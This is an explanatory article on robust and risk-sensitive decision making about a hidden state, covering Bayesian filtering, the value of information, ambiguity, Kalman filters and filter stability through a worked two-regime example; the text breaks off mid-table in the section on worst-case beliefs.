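# Robust and risk-sensitive learning about a hidden state: beliefs, actions and the value of information

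## Hidden states, doubt about models, and what information is worth

Decision theory, economics and control theory all study robust and risk-sensitive learning about a hidden state. An agent acts repeatedly while a condition it cannot observe, such as the state of the economy, affects both its payoffs and the signals it receives. The agent uses a probability model to learn about the condition from the signals. It also suspects that the model is wrong, so it looks for plans that still perform tolerably if the true probabilities differ somewhat from the model's. Economists call such plans robust. The term "risk-sensitive" comes from control engineering and describes a way of scoring plans that gives bad outcomes more weight than a plain average does. The two approaches often recommend the same decisions.

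The usual example is a central bank, which has to set interest rates without directly observing which regime the economy is in, using models based on periods that may not resemble the next one. The non-technical summary of Hansen and Sargent's *Recursive robust estimation and control without commitment* (2005) points to 2003, when inflation and short-term interest rates were at record lows. Policy based on models that had forecast well while inflation was positive might have been disastrous under deflation.

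### A two-regime example

Suppose the world is in one of two regimes, Good or Bad. In each period the agent chooses between a risky action, which pays +1 in Good and −1 in Bad, and a safe action, which pays 0 in both. Before choosing, the agent may see a signal, "up" or "down". The probability of "up" is 0.7 in Good and 0.3 in Bad. Suppose for now that the agent does not observe its payoffs, since a single payoff from the risky action would reveal the regime.

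If the agent assigns probability p to Good, the risky action has an expected payoff of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. An agent that trusts its probabilities takes the risky action when p is above 0.5 and the safe one when p is below 0.5.

The regime is a hidden Markov state, meaning an unobserved condition whose next value depends only on its present value (and perhaps on the action). The agent learns about it by Bayes' rule. Start at p = 0.5 and imagine 100 situations that look alike to the agent, 50 of them Good and 50 Bad. The signal reads "up" in 35 of the Good ones and in 15 of the Bad ones. An agent that sees "up" is therefore in one of 50 situations, 35 of them Good, and its belief moves from 0.5 to 0.7. In general, after "up",

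p′ = 0.7p / (0.7p + 0.3(1 − p)),

where the denominator is the overall chance of "up". After "down" the 0.7 and the 0.3 change places, and a belief of 0.5 falls to 0.3. A second "up" would lift 0.7 to about 0.84, while a "down" after an "up" brings the belief back to exactly 0.5.

### Why a belief can serve as the state

Twenty up-or-down signals can arrive in just over a million different sequences, so a plan that assigned an action to each sequence would be useless in practice. But if the regime does not change, the agent can end up with only 21 different beliefs, because only the number of ups minus the number of downs matters.

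The reduction works because the agent's future depends on past signals only through its present belief, p. The expected payoff of each action today depends on p, and so does the chance that the next signal is "up", which is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) if the regime does not change. Bayes' rule then gives the next belief from p and that signal.

Hansen and Sargent set up the general problem in this way. The state for planning consists of whatever the agent can observe, together with its probability distribution over the hidden part, and Bayes' rule supplies the law by which that distribution moves. Statisticians call this distribution, given all signals so far, the filtered belief, or simply the filter. The best plan solves a Bellman equation, the standard recursion of dynamic programming. In the two-regime example it reads

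W(p) = the maximum over actions of [expected payoff at p + β × expected W(p′)],

where W(p) is the value of standing at belief p and β, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later payoffs. The equation trades off two things that an action can do, namely earn a payoff now and change what the agent will know later. In the simple version of the example the signal arrives whatever the agent does, so only the payoff matters to the choice.

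All of this assumes that the probability model is correct. Hansen and Sargent write that a decision maker "expresses faith in his model when he uses Bayes' rule" to work out how the belief will change.

### What a signal is worth to an agent that trusts its model

The value of information is the value of the best plan with a signal minus the value of the best plan without it. *Weighted Garbling* (2024), a paper on how to rank signals, uses the same definition.

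Suppose an agent trusts its model, has belief p = 0.5 and makes a single choice. Without the signal, both actions have an expected payoff of 0. With it, the agent sees "up" half the time, raises its belief to 0.7 and takes the risky action, which has an expected payoff of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The other half of the time it sees "down", takes the safe action and gets 0. The signal raises the expected payoff from 0 to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so it is worth 0.2, the most the agent should give up to get it. A signal that was always right would be worth 0.5.

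For an agent of this kind, a free signal never has negative value. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof of this in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea further back, to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 article by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Good wanted to answer a question from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. If the probability of a horse winning is p₁ on some of the evidence and p₂ on all of it, and both figures are correct relative to their evidence, why should anyone prefer to bet using p₂?

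The proof rests on a fact about the order of two operations. For each action and each signal, multiply the payoff in each regime by the joint probability of that regime and that signal, and add the results. At p = 0.5 the example gives these entries:

| | "up" | "down" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky action | 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.2 | 0.15 − 0.35 = −0.2 | 0 |
| Safe action | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best entry in the column | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

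An agent without the signal must pick one row, and both rows total 0. An agent with the signal can pick the best entry in each column, for a total of 0.2. Choosing column by column can never do worse, because the agent can always pick the same row each time. The two totals are equal only when one action is best whatever the signal, as at p = 0.9, where the belief stays near 0.79 even after "down".

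The statistician David Blackwell asked when one signal is better than another for every agent of this kind, whatever its payoffs. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) counts signal A as more informative than signal B if a decision maker can attain with A every pattern of expected losses that it can attain with B. He showed that this holds whenever B is a garbling of A, meaning that someone who sees only A can reproduce B by adding random noise. For example, a signal that is right with probability 0.8 becomes the 0.7 signal if a random device flips its reading one time in six, but no such device turns the 0.7 signal into the 0.8 one. At p = 0.5, the 0.8 signal is worth 0.3 and the 0.7 signal is worth 0.2.

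In 1951 Blackwell proved the converse for problems with two states, such as Good and Bad: if A is more informative than B, then B must be a garbling of A. Sherman and Stein extended the equivalence to more states for signals with finitely many readings, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, extended it to signals with infinitely many. Good's result is a special case, since pure noise is a garbling of any signal. The ranking is incomplete, because in many pairs of signals each is better than the other for some decision problem.

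The theorem is easier to picture in terms of beliefs. *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, an online QuantEcon lecture, stresses that the beliefs an agent may reach after a signal must average to its prior belief. At p = 0.5, the 0.7 signal leads to a belief of 0.7 or 0.3, and a 0.8 signal leads to 0.8 or 0.2. Both pairs average 0.5, but the better signal's beliefs are further apart. The value of acting on a belief is max(0, 2p − 1), which is flat up to 0.5 and rises after it. This function is convex, so spreading the beliefs out can raise the average value but never lower it.

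The guarantee that more information never hurts depends on Bayes' rule. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, studies agents whose beliefs are some fixed distortion of the Bayesian ones. He proves that, within this class, only Bayes' rule makes more information always at least as good and, for any strictly better signal, sometimes strictly better. The guarantee also requires a single probability distribution that the agent is willing to act on. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not extend to agents with imprecise probabilities.

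### Risk and ambiguity

Economists speak of risk when the agent knows the probabilities, and of ambiguity when it is unsure which probabilities are right. Frank Knight made a similar distinction in 1921. For decades, many economists doubted that it affected behaviour, because people might act as if they had assigned probabilities even without statistics. Savage's axioms for rational choice supported this view, since anyone who obeys them acts as if maximising expected utility under some definite probabilities.

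Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, proposed a test with two urns. Urn I holds 100 balls, red and black, in a ratio that the chooser does not know. Urn II holds exactly 50 red and 50 black. Drawing a ball of the colour bet on wins $100. Most people Ellsberg asked did not care which colour they bet on within either urn. But they preferred to draw from Urn II whether the bet was on red or black.

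No probabilities fit both preferences. The choice on red implies that the chance of red in Urn I is below one half, and the choice on black implies the same for black, but the two chances must add up to 1.

Ellsberg's evidence about people in general was thin. He put hypothetical questions to academic colleagues and seminar audiences, and a small minority favoured Urn I both times. He could, however, cite an almost identical experiment by John Chipman that strongly supported the majority pattern. His point about rationality is harder to dismiss, because a number of people, including Savage himself, kept to their choices after seeing that these broke the axioms. The pattern barely changed when people first saw a sample of two balls, one red and one black.

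Ellsberg treated ambiguity as a quality of a person's information that depends on its amount, type and reliability, and on whether the sources agree. He also suggested a decision rule based on a weighted average of two numbers, the expected payoff under a best estimate and the lowest expected payoff under any distribution that still seems reasonable. The weight on the best estimate reflects the chooser's confidence in it. Suppose the best estimate for Urn I is 50 red balls, the weight on it is 0.8, and any ratio of red to black still seems reasonable. A bet on red or on black from Urn I is then worth 0.8 × $50 + 0.2 × $0 = $40, against $50 from Urn II.

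In the two-regime example, an agent can be as confident in the figures p = 0.5 and 0.7 as it would be about Urn II, or much less confident, as it would be about Urn I, but Bayes' rule works the same way in both cases.

### Distrusting a model

In this literature, an agent that distrusts its model still treats it as the best single description of the world, but allows that another model close to it may generate the data. Hansen and Sargent call the favoured model the approximating model and consider alternatives near it. In their framework, the agent doubts both the probabilities of the next signal given the hidden state (is the signal really right 70 per cent of the time?) and the probabilities of the hidden state itself (is p really 0.5?).

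Relative entropy measures how far an alternative model is from the approximating model. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an outcome's probability under the alternative model to its probability under the approximating model, averaged over outcomes using the alternative model's probabilities. It is zero when the models agree, grows as they move apart, and is infinite if the alternative allows an outcome that the approximating model rules out. If a signal is right with probability 0.7 under the approximating model and 0.6 under the alternative, relative entropy is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.3), or about 0.023. If the signal is no better than a coin toss under the alternative, it is about 0.087.

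These numbers measure how fast evidence would expose the error. Suppose the signal is right 60 per cent of the time, and a statistician learns afterwards which regime held at each date. Entropy adds up over independent observations, so ten signals would typically yield odds of only about 5 to 4 against the 0.7 model, and a hundred would yield odds of between 9 and 10 to 1. An agent that never sees the regime has less evidence. Hansen and Sargent chose the measure for this reason. They assume that the approximating model fits past data well, so the alternatives worth guarding against are those that past data could not easily have ruled out.

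A robust plan does well under the worst of these alternatives. To find it, the theory introduces an imaginary opponent who picks the model under which the agent's plan does worst, subject to a penalty of θ for every unit of relative entropy. An infinite θ rules out any distortion, so the agent fully trusts its own model, while a small θ represents strong doubt. Economists call this way of ranking plans multiplier preferences. The exact solution to the opponent's problem is an exponential average. The opponent is a device for finding weak points in a plan, and using it does not assume that nature is hostile.

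Hansen and Sargent assume that the doubting agent still processes its signals with Bayes' rule under the approximating model. They keep the resulting belief as the summary of the past, even though the agent distrusts the model that produced it. This keeps the problem tractable. They examine what the assumption means in separate work on an agent that commits to a worst-case model.

### Where the theory came from

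The methods come from two lines of work that began separately. In control engineering, D. H. Jacobson started risk-sensitive control in 1973 by applying an exponential adjustment to the quantity a controller tries to optimise, and Peter Whittle published a book on the method in 1990. In economics, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed max-min expected utility in 1989 in response to Ellsberg's problem. Their agent holds a set of probability distributions and ranks each plan by its lowest expected utility over the set. If the set runs from p = 0.4 to p = 0.6, the risky action in the two-regime example scores 2 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.2, so the agent chooses the safe action.

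Gilboa and Schmeidler left open which distributions belong in the set. In *Robustness and Uncertainty Aversion*, Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2002) used robust control theory to define the set as all perturbations of the approximating model within some limit on relative entropy. They proved that for any such limit there is a penalty θ on relative entropy that leads to the same decisions, although the two formulations rank plans differently overall. They also gave a condition under which a robust plan is also the best plan for an agent who fully trusts one particular, pessimistically tilted model.

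The link to risk sensitivity is easiest to see in problems with linear dynamics and quadratic payoffs. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence and Model Uncertainty* shows that in these problems, robust control with penalty θ and risk-sensitive control with parameter −1/θ give identical decision rules. The rule does not depend on the amount of noise when θ is infinite, meaning the agent trusts its model, but it does when θ is finite. Because the rules are identical, an observer who sees only the decisions cannot tell an agent that doubts its model from one that trusts its model but is more averse to risk.

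These earlier results assumed the state was visible. In a 2005 paper, Hansen and Sargent extended them to hidden states, with one adjustment for doubt about what happens given the hidden state and another for doubt about the belief over that state.

### The order of the steps

Someone who builds such a model, or has to judge one, needs to settle the following matters, roughly in this order.

1. Modelling the hidden state. Is the regime fixed for good, or can it switch, so that old signals lose their relevance?
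2. Choosing which beliefs to distrust. Does the doubt concern the signal probabilities, the filtered belief, or both?
3. Computing robust beliefs and actions. What tilted belief does the doubt produce, and which action is best under it?
4. Setting the penalty. How small can θ become before the agent is guarding against models that its data would already have exposed?
5. Computing what a signal is worth. How much of the 0.2 remains once the agent doubts its model?
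6. Deciding when to stop observing. At what belief should the agent quit collecting signals and commit itself?
7. Deciding how much to experiment. When should it accept a lower payoff today for an action that reveals more about the regime?
8. Checking whether learning converges. Does the belief settle down, and does it settle on the truth?
9. Testing the policy when the hidden state shifts. How badly does the plan do if the regime changes in a way that the model did not allow for?

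## Modelling the hidden state as fixed or changing

In the two-regime example, the regime may be fixed, so that the agent is learning which one holds, or it may switch occasionally, so that the agent has to keep track of the current one. This choice is part of the approximating model. It comes before any question about the agent's doubts, because it determines how much uncertainty the agent still has after a long run of signals.

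### A fixed state

Learning about a fixed regime is easiest to follow in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are 0 at p = 0.5 and grow without limit as p approaches 1. Bayes' rule adds ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.847, to the log odds after every "up" and subtracts it after every "down". In Good, 70 per cent of signals read "up", so the log odds rise by 0.4 × 0.847 = 0.339 per signal on average. This average is also the relative entropy between the signal's probabilities in Good and those in Bad. Twenty signals typically take a belief of 0.5 to about 0.999. By the law of large numbers, the log odds grow without limit, so the belief converges to 1. In Bad it converges to 0.

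J. L. Doob proved a general version of this in 1949. Mueller, Akkari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Control Under Stationary Ambiguity*, restate it for a hidden quantity X that is drawn once from a known prior distribution, with signals that are independent of one another given X. If any two values of X imply different signal probabilities, a condition called identifiability, then with probability one, under the agent's own probabilities, the belief about X converges to certainty on the true value and the variance of X given the signals falls to zero. A signal that was right only half the time would break the condition, because "up" would be equally likely in both regimes and the belief would never leave 0.5. The theorem assumes that the true value is drawn from the prior, so it gives no guarantee to an agent whose prior excludes the truth.

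The agent cannot expect its uncertainty about a fixed quantity to grow, even when the quantity is not identifiable. Mueller and colleagues derive this from the law of total variance, which implies that the quantity's variance given more signals is, on average, no larger than its variance given fewer.

When the regime is fixed, an agent that distrusts its beliefs guards less and less against being wrong about the regime as signals accumulate. Lowering the probability of Good by 0.1 gives a relative entropy of about 0.02 when the belief is 0.5, and about 0.37 when it is 0.999, so for a given θ the same change in belief is penalised more heavily as the agent grows more certain. After enough signals, it acts almost as if it knew the regime. Mueller and colleagues call this vanishing ambiguity. Engineers who train a decision rule in a simulator often introduce it unintentionally, by drawing an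 uncertain parameter at random for each simulated run and holding it fixed until the run ends. The trained rule then comes to rely on inferring the parameter. That is reasonable if the real parameter is fixed, but in financial markets it can shift at any time. In the hedging experiments of Mueller and colleagues, rules trained this way lost their robustness as a run went on.

### A state that changes

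Now suppose that the regime switches with probability 0.1 in each period, so that a spell of Good or Bad lasts ten periods on average. The agent updates its belief in two steps. Before the signal arrives, it allows for a possible switch, which turns p into

q = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

It then applies Bayes' rule as before, with q in place of p, to reach its new belief p′.

The prediction step pulls the belief towards 0.5, which limits how sure the agent can become. The table shows the belief in Good after an unbroken run of "up" signals.

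| "Up" signals in a row | Fixed regime, start at 0.5 | Switching regime, start at 0.5 | Switching regime, start at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.955 |
| 2 | 0.845 | 0.819 | 0.937 |
| 3 | 0.927 | 0.878 | 0.929 |
| 5 | 0.986 | 0.916 | 0.925 |
| 10 | 0.9998 | 0.924 | 0.924 |

With switching, repeated "up" signals move the belief towards a ceiling, where another "up" exactly offsets the effect of the prediction step. Setting p′ = p gives 3.2p² − 2.2p − 0.7 = 0, whose positive root is about 0.924. Repeated "down" signals move the belief towards a floor of about 0.076. If an agent's belief starts between these bounds, it stays between them, so a cautious agent can never rule out Bad.

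The ceiling on the belief depends on how often the regime switches. It is 0.992 if the switching probability is 0.01 and 0.789 if it is 0.3. If the probability is 0.5, the next regime is equally likely to be either one, so earlier signals carry no information about it and the ceiling is 0.7, the belief after a single "up".

Switching also makes old signals lose their influence. In the fixed model, an agent that has seen ten "ups" in a row needs ten "downs" to return to a belief of 0.5. In the switching model, one "down" lowers the belief from its ceiling to 0.69 and a second lowers it to 0.45, at which point an agent that trusts its model abandons the risky action. If the regime is in fact fixed at Good, any two "downs" in a row make this agent mistakenly choose the safe action. The chance of this at any two consecutive dates is 0.09, however long the agent has been watching.

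The order of the signals matters too. Starting from 0.5, an "up" followed by a "down" leaves the belief at 0.454, because the later signal counts for more. The number of "ups" minus the number of "downs" is therefore no longer an adequate summary of the past, as it was when the regime was fixed. The belief is still an adequate summary, and the Bellman equation keeps its form, with the two-step formula for p′ replacing the old one.

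A modeller who is unsure of the switching probability might add it to the model as a second unknown. The modeller then has to choose whether to treat the switching probability as fixed or changing, as with the hidden state itself. If it is fixed, the argument from total variance applies to it, and the agent's uncertainty about it cannot grow on average.

The same two steps work for any finite number of regimes. Let π_i be the present belief in regime i, P_ij the probability that regime j follows regime i, and R_j(y) the probability of signal y in regime j. Then

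π′_j = R_j(y) Σ_i π_i P_ij / Σ_k R_k(y) Σ_i π_i P_ik.

Chigansky and van Handel (2010), in *A complete solution to Blackwell's unique ergodicity problem for hidden Markov chains*, write this as a matrix multiplication. Each signal y has a matrix M(y) with entries P_ij R_j(y). The agent multiplies its row of beliefs by M(y) and rescales the result to sum to 1. In the example, the matrix for "up" has rows (0.63, 0.03) and (0.07, 0.27). Beliefs of (0.5, 0.5) become (0.35, 0.15), which rescale to (0.7, 0.3). For a whole history of signals, the agent can multiply its initial beliefs by the product of the signals' matrices and rescale only once, at the end.

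### The same contrast on a continuous scale

Many hidden states, such as the trend growth of an economy, take any value on a line. Suppose that the state follows X′ = 0.9X + noise, where the noise has variance 0.19, and that the agent observes X plus an error of variance 1. The variance of the state itself then settles at 1, since 0.81 × 1 + 0.19 = 1. If the noises and the starting belief are normally distributed, every later belief is normal too, and the agent need only keep track of its mean m and its variance V. The procedure for doing this is the Kalman filter:

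- Predict: the mean becomes 0.9m and the variance becomes S = 0.81V + 0.19.
- Update: after a signal y, the new mean is 0.9m + K(y − 0.9m), where K = S/(S + 1), and the new variance is S/(S + 1).

The variance stops changing when V = S/(S + 1). This is equivalent to 0.81V² + 0.38V − 0.19 = 0, which gives V ≈ 0.304. For a fixed state, the prediction step leaves the variance unchanged, and each signal turns V into V/(V + 1). Each signal therefore adds 1 to 1/V, so a prior variance of 1 becomes 1/(1 + t) after t signals.

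| Signals seen | Fixed state, prior variance 1 | Changing state, prior variance 1 | Changing state, known at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.160 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.373 | 0.242 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.330 | 0.279 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.308 | 0.300 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 0.304 |

In the right-hand column the agent begins with perfect knowledge and loses it, because the state moves faster than the signals can track it.

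Past signals also carry different weights in the two models. With a fixed state, the estimate after t signals is their sum divided by 1 + t, so every signal counts equally. With a changing state in the steady regime, the new estimate is 0.627 times the old one plus 0.304 times the new signal. A signal from ten periods ago therefore has less than 1 per cent of the weight of today's.

The Kalman variance follows the same path whatever the signals are. This is specific to linear models with normal noise. In the two-regime example, the variance of the belief is p(1 − p), which ranges from 0.07 when p is at its ceiling to 0.25 when p = 0.5, depending on whether the signals agree or conflict.

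### Stationary filters

A filter is stationary if the beliefs at any run of dates t, t + 1, …, t + k have the same joint distribution as the beliefs at t + s, t + s + 1, …, t + s + k, for every shift s. The belief can still change from period to period, and it can be vaguer in some periods than in others, but it cannot drift systematically towards more or less certainty over time.

A switching regime does not guarantee a stationary filter. If the agent starts with a belief of 0.5 and no signals, the variance of its belief is 0.25. Averaged over the possible signals, the variance is 0.21 after one signal, 0.192 after two and 0.183 after three. It keeps falling, by smaller and smaller amounts, because the agent has more evidence at each date. Mueller and colleagues give the standard sufficient condition for a stationary filter, which is that the state and the signals are jointly stationary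 and the record of signals extends into the infinite past.

The proof starts with an agent that uses only the last ℓ signals. The agent always applies the same formula to these signals, whose joint distribution is by assumption the same at every date, so its beliefs are stationary. As ℓ grows, these beliefs converge to the belief based on the entire past, by a standard theorem on accumulating information (martingale convergence), so that belief is stationary too.

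To apply the condition, a modeller has to make the state and the signals jointly stationary. If each signal depends only on the present regime and fresh noise, a stationary regime is enough. In one simple recipe, which Mueller and colleagues call the refresh latent model, the hidden parameter stays the same with probability 1 − α and is redrawn from a fixed distribution with probability α. The two-regime example uses this model with α = 0.2 and a redraw that is equally likely to produce Good or Bad. Half of the redraws leave the regime unchanged, so it switches with probability 0.1.

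When signals depend on earlier signals, as prices depend on earlier prices, the process can be stable in each regime and still explode when the regime changes. One example is a signal with two components. In regime A, the new first component is twice the old second one, and the new second component is zero. In regime B, the new second component is twice the old first one, and the new first component is zero. If either regime lasts, the signal dies out within two periods, but if the regimes alternate, it doubles every period. Mueller and colleagues cite a result of Stenflo (2001) whose conditions rule out such cases. The result compares two copies of the signal process that start from different values and receive the same noise. A stationary solution exists if the expected distance between the copies shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at each step, whatever the regime, and a single step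 from some reference value does not move the signal too far on average.

Stationarity does not guarantee a sensible amount of uncertainty. Suppose the regime is fixed and the agent has been watching it forever. The state and signals are jointly stationary, so the filter is too, but by Doob's theorem the agent has already learned the regime and its uncertainty is always zero. A subtler problem arises if the regime changes but the signal's accuracy was set once, before history began, at either 70 or 90 per cent. The filter is still stationary, but the agent is on average less certain in some histories than in others, however long they run. A modeller can rule this out by also requiring the filter to be ergodic, meaning that any single long history displays the full range of behaviour.

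Later steps also depend on these assumptions. For example, *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (Christensen, 2019) assumes a stationary, ergodic state before proving that the value of a robust plan exists and is unique.

### Forgetting the starting belief

Real agents have no infinite past, so they start from some belief, which may be a poor one. It matters whether the effect of that belief wears off. Mathematicians call a filter stable, or say that it forgets its starting point, if two agents who start from different beliefs but see the same signals end up agreeing.

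In the switching example, the effect of an agent's initial belief fades over time, as the example's two columns in the first table suggest. When two agents with different beliefs both see an "up", Bayes' rule adds 0.847 to the log odds of each, so the gap between their log odds stays the same. The prediction step then pulls both beliefs towards 0.5, which shrinks the gap by at least a fifth every period, whatever the signals. If one agent starts out certain of Good and the other certain of Bad, their beliefs differ by at most 0.013 after 21 periods. Baxendale, Chigansky and Liptser, in *Asymptotic Stability of the Wonham Filter*, apply the same argument to any finite number of states, using a measure of distance that reduces to the gap in log odds when there are two.

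Chigansky and Liptser (2004), in *Stability of nonlinear filters in nonmixing case*, describe a condition on the state alone. If every regime can follow every regime within one period, the filter forgets exponentially fast, at a rate no lower than the smallest transition probability divided by the largest. This lower bound is 1/9 in the example, which is cruder than the bound from log odds but holds however the signals work. They also show that the condition is stricter than necessary. If the chain can get from any state to any other in some common number of steps, it is enough that the chain can reach every state in one step from a single state.

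The filter does not always forget its starting point when the hidden state does. Hiroshi Kunita published a theorem in 1971 saying that it does for signals with noise, and other authors built on it for decades before a gap in the proof came to light. Baxendale and colleagues analyse a continuous-time counterexample which shows that the missing step fails in general, and they credit an earlier discrete-time version to T. Kaijser. A discrete-time version goes as follows.

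Four states form a cycle, 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 1. In each period the state stays where it is or moves one step forward, each with probability 1/2. The agent observes only whether the state is odd or even, without error. Every step changes odd to even or back, so the agent can count the steps exactly. But the agent cannot tell from the count whether the state started at 1 or 3.

Suppose the first signal is "odd" and an agent gives probability 0.7 to state 1 and 0.3 to state 3. After the first step it gives 0.7 to state 2 and 0.3 to state 4, after the next 0.7 to state 3 and 0.3 to state 1, and so on. A second agent that starts with 0.5 on each of the two possible states continues to give each possible state 0.5. The two agents' beliefs never get any closer, although the state is soon equally likely to be in any of the four positions, wherever it started.

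The counterexample also shows where the gap in the proof is. Kunita took for granted that information that becomes useless on its own must also become useless when combined with the signals. In the counterexample, the state's position a thousand periods ago is useless on its own for guessing its position today, but combined with the full record of signals it gives today's position exactly.

Noise removes the problem, because an agent that sometimes misreads odd as even loses count, and its belief about the start gradually stops mattering. Baxendale and colleagues prove that in their version any amount of observation noise is enough to make the agent forget its starting belief. van Handel (2009), in *The stability of conditional Markov processes and Markov chains in random environments*, proves a much more general result under two conditions. The distribution of the state must converge to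 a single long-run distribution wherever it starts, and every signal reading must be possible in every state. Any two agents then end up in agreement, whatever their starting beliefs. All the counterexamples known to van Handel depended on noiseless signals.

### The long-run distribution of beliefs

David Blackwell, whose ranking of signals appears in the previous section, came to a closely related question through information theory in 1957, when he wanted a formula for the entropy rate of a signal, roughly the unpredictability it adds per period. His formula required the long-run distribution of the filtered belief, so he asked when that distribution is unique. He conjectured that it is unique whenever the hidden chain can get from every state to every other. Kaijser later observed that one of Blackwell's own examples refuted this.

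The conjecture fails in a two-state example from Kochman and Reeds (2006), *A simple proof of Kaijser's unique ergodicity result for hidden Markov α-chains*. The state stays or swaps with probability 1/2 each, and the signal reveals only whether it swapped. An agent that starts with a belief of 0.7 in one state moves between 0.7 and 0.3 forever, while one that starts at 0.6 moves between 0.6 and 0.4. The belief therefore has infinitely many possible long-run distributions, even though each period's state is independent of the previous one.

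Kaijser gave a sufficient condition in 1975. The chain must not be periodic, and there must be some finite run of signals that can occur and during which every starting state compatible with the run can lead to every final state compatible with it. In the switching example, a single "up" is enough, because all four entries of its matrix are positive. Kochman and Reeds weakened the condition, and Chigansky and van Handel proved the weaker version necessary and sufficient for finite chains. It requires runs of signals whose matrices, suitably rescaled, come arbitrarily close to a matrix that sends every belief it does not rule out to the same updated belief.

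Chigansky and van Handel show that Blackwell's question and the question about forgetting have the same answer. The belief has a unique long-run distribution exactly when the filter forgets its starting belief, provided that the starting beliefs being compared allow the same states. Both properties are also equivalent to a third, that an agent with an infinite record of signals would gain nothing from learning where the state was in the remote past. In the four-state cycle, that information would reveal the current state.

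In practice a modeller can usually avoid the exact condition, which involves limits of matrix products. For a finite chain, Chigansky and van Handel list two simpler tests, and passing either is enough:

- The chain has no fixed rhythm, and any signal can accompany any possible transition.
- No two different starting distributions of the state produce the same probabilities for all future signals, a property called observability, which for finite chains is a matter of linear algebra.

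The switching example passes both tests. If its signals were uninformative, it would fail the observability test, but the filter would still forget its starting belief, because the prediction step alone would bring all beliefs to 0.5. A regime that strictly alternated between Good and Bad and had uninformative signals would fail both tests, and a belief of 0.7 would flip between 0.7 and 0.3 forever. Observability also covers some states that never settle into a long-run distribution, which is why *Observability and nonlinear filtering* (2007) uses it in place of conditions on how the state mixes.

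The harm from a filter that does not forget depends on the agent's payoffs. *Phase Transitions in Nonlinear Filtering* (2014) shows that if the starting state has finite entropy, forecasts of the next signal lose their dependence on the starting belief, even where beliefs about the state do not. The starting state then contains a limited amount of information, so it can contribute almost nothing to most signals in an endless series. In the four-state cycle, both agents always give "odd" and "even" the right probabilities for the next period. Their disagreement therefore does not matter to an agent whose payoff depends only on the signals. It does matter to an agent that wins in state 1 and loses in state 3, and that agent cannot learn from any number of further signals which starting belief was right.

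### Starting a finite problem

A model that begins at date 1 needs a starting belief, and convenient choices often distort the first few periods. Mueller and colleagues give the example of the Heston option-pricing model, in which the volatility of a share price is itself random. Analysts who simulate it commonly start the hidden variance at a known number. The decision maker is then too confident at first and becomes less sure as the run goes on, as in the right-hand column of the Kalman table. Starting from the long-run distribution of the state with no signals makes the decision maker too unsure at first, since an agent in a continuing world would already have seen some signals.

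One remedy is a warm-up period. Mueller and colleagues recommend choosing stationary dynamics, drawing the state and the signal from their joint long-run distribution H periods before the problem begins, and simulating forward. The decision rule receives the warm-up signals but takes no actions until date 1. As H grows, uncertainty at any given date converges to its level with an infinite past. This holds for any stationary model, but it does not show how large H should be.

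The length of warm-up needed depends on how quickly the filter forgets its starting belief. In the switching example, a warm-up of 21 periods brings the belief to within 0.013 of the belief based on an infinite past, and 30 periods bring it to within 0.002, whatever the starting belief. In the Kalman example, five signals reduce the variance from 1 to 0.308, close to its limit of 0.304. If the regime switches with probability 0.01, prediction shrinks the gap in log odds between two beliefs by as little as 2 per cent a period, so the guaranteed warm-up is longer. Where the filter does not forget, as in the four-state cycle, the starting belief still matters however long the warm-up.

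The other remedy is to draw the starting belief from the filter's long-run distribution. In the Kalman example, the state has variance 1 and the belief has variance 0.304, so the mean of the belief must have variance 0.696. The modeller draws m from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.696, and then draws the state from a normal distribution with mean m and variance 0.304. The two-regime example has no such formula, so the modeller runs one long simulation, discards the opening stretch, picks one of the remaining beliefs at random and sets the regime to Good with that probability. If the modeller instead drew the regime separately, by tossing a fair coin, the agent's starting belief would carry no information about it, and the regime would be Bad half the time even when the agent's belief in Good was 0.9.

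## Choosing which beliefs to distrust

Each period the filter gives the agent a belief p that the state is Good. That belief depends on the signal's accuracy of 0.7, the switching probability and the agent's starting belief, any of which could be wrong. The modeller chooses which of these the agent doubts, and that choice determines how cautious the agent is and whether its caution lasts. One formula covers every case, and it is easiest to derive when the agent doubts only one belief.

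### The worst case under a penalty

Suppose a plan pays V_i in regime i, and the approximating model gives regime i the probability p_i. The imaginary opponent picks other probabilities p̃_i to minimise the expected payoff plus θ times the relative entropy:

Σ p̃_i V_i + θ Σ p̃_i ln(p̃_i/p_i).

To solve this, tilt the original probabilities towards the regimes in which the plan does badly:

p*_i = p_i exp(−V_i/θ) / Z, where Z = Σ p_i exp(−V_i/θ).

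Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logs gives ln(p*_i/p_i) = −V_i/θ − ln Z. Now write ln(p̃_i/p_i) as ln(p̃_i/p*_i) + ln(p*_i/p_i) and substitute. The payoffs cancel, and the opponent's objective becomes

−θ ln Z + θ Σ p̃_i ln(p̃_i/p*_i).

The remaining sum is the relative entropy of p̃ from p*, which is never negative and is zero only when p̃ equals p*. The opponent's best choice is therefore p*, and the minimum is −θ ln Z = −θ ln E[exp(−V/θ)], the entropic value of the plan. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, relies on a general version of this result that holds for any bounded payoff and any probability distribution.

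In the two-regime example, take the risky action with p = 0.8 and θ = 1. Here Z = 0.8e⁻¹ + 0.2e = 0.838, so the entropic value is 0.177. The worst-case belief in Good is 0.8e⁻¹/0.838, or 0.351. Other beliefs cost the opponent more than they gain:

| Belief in Good | Expected payoff | Entropy cost | Total |
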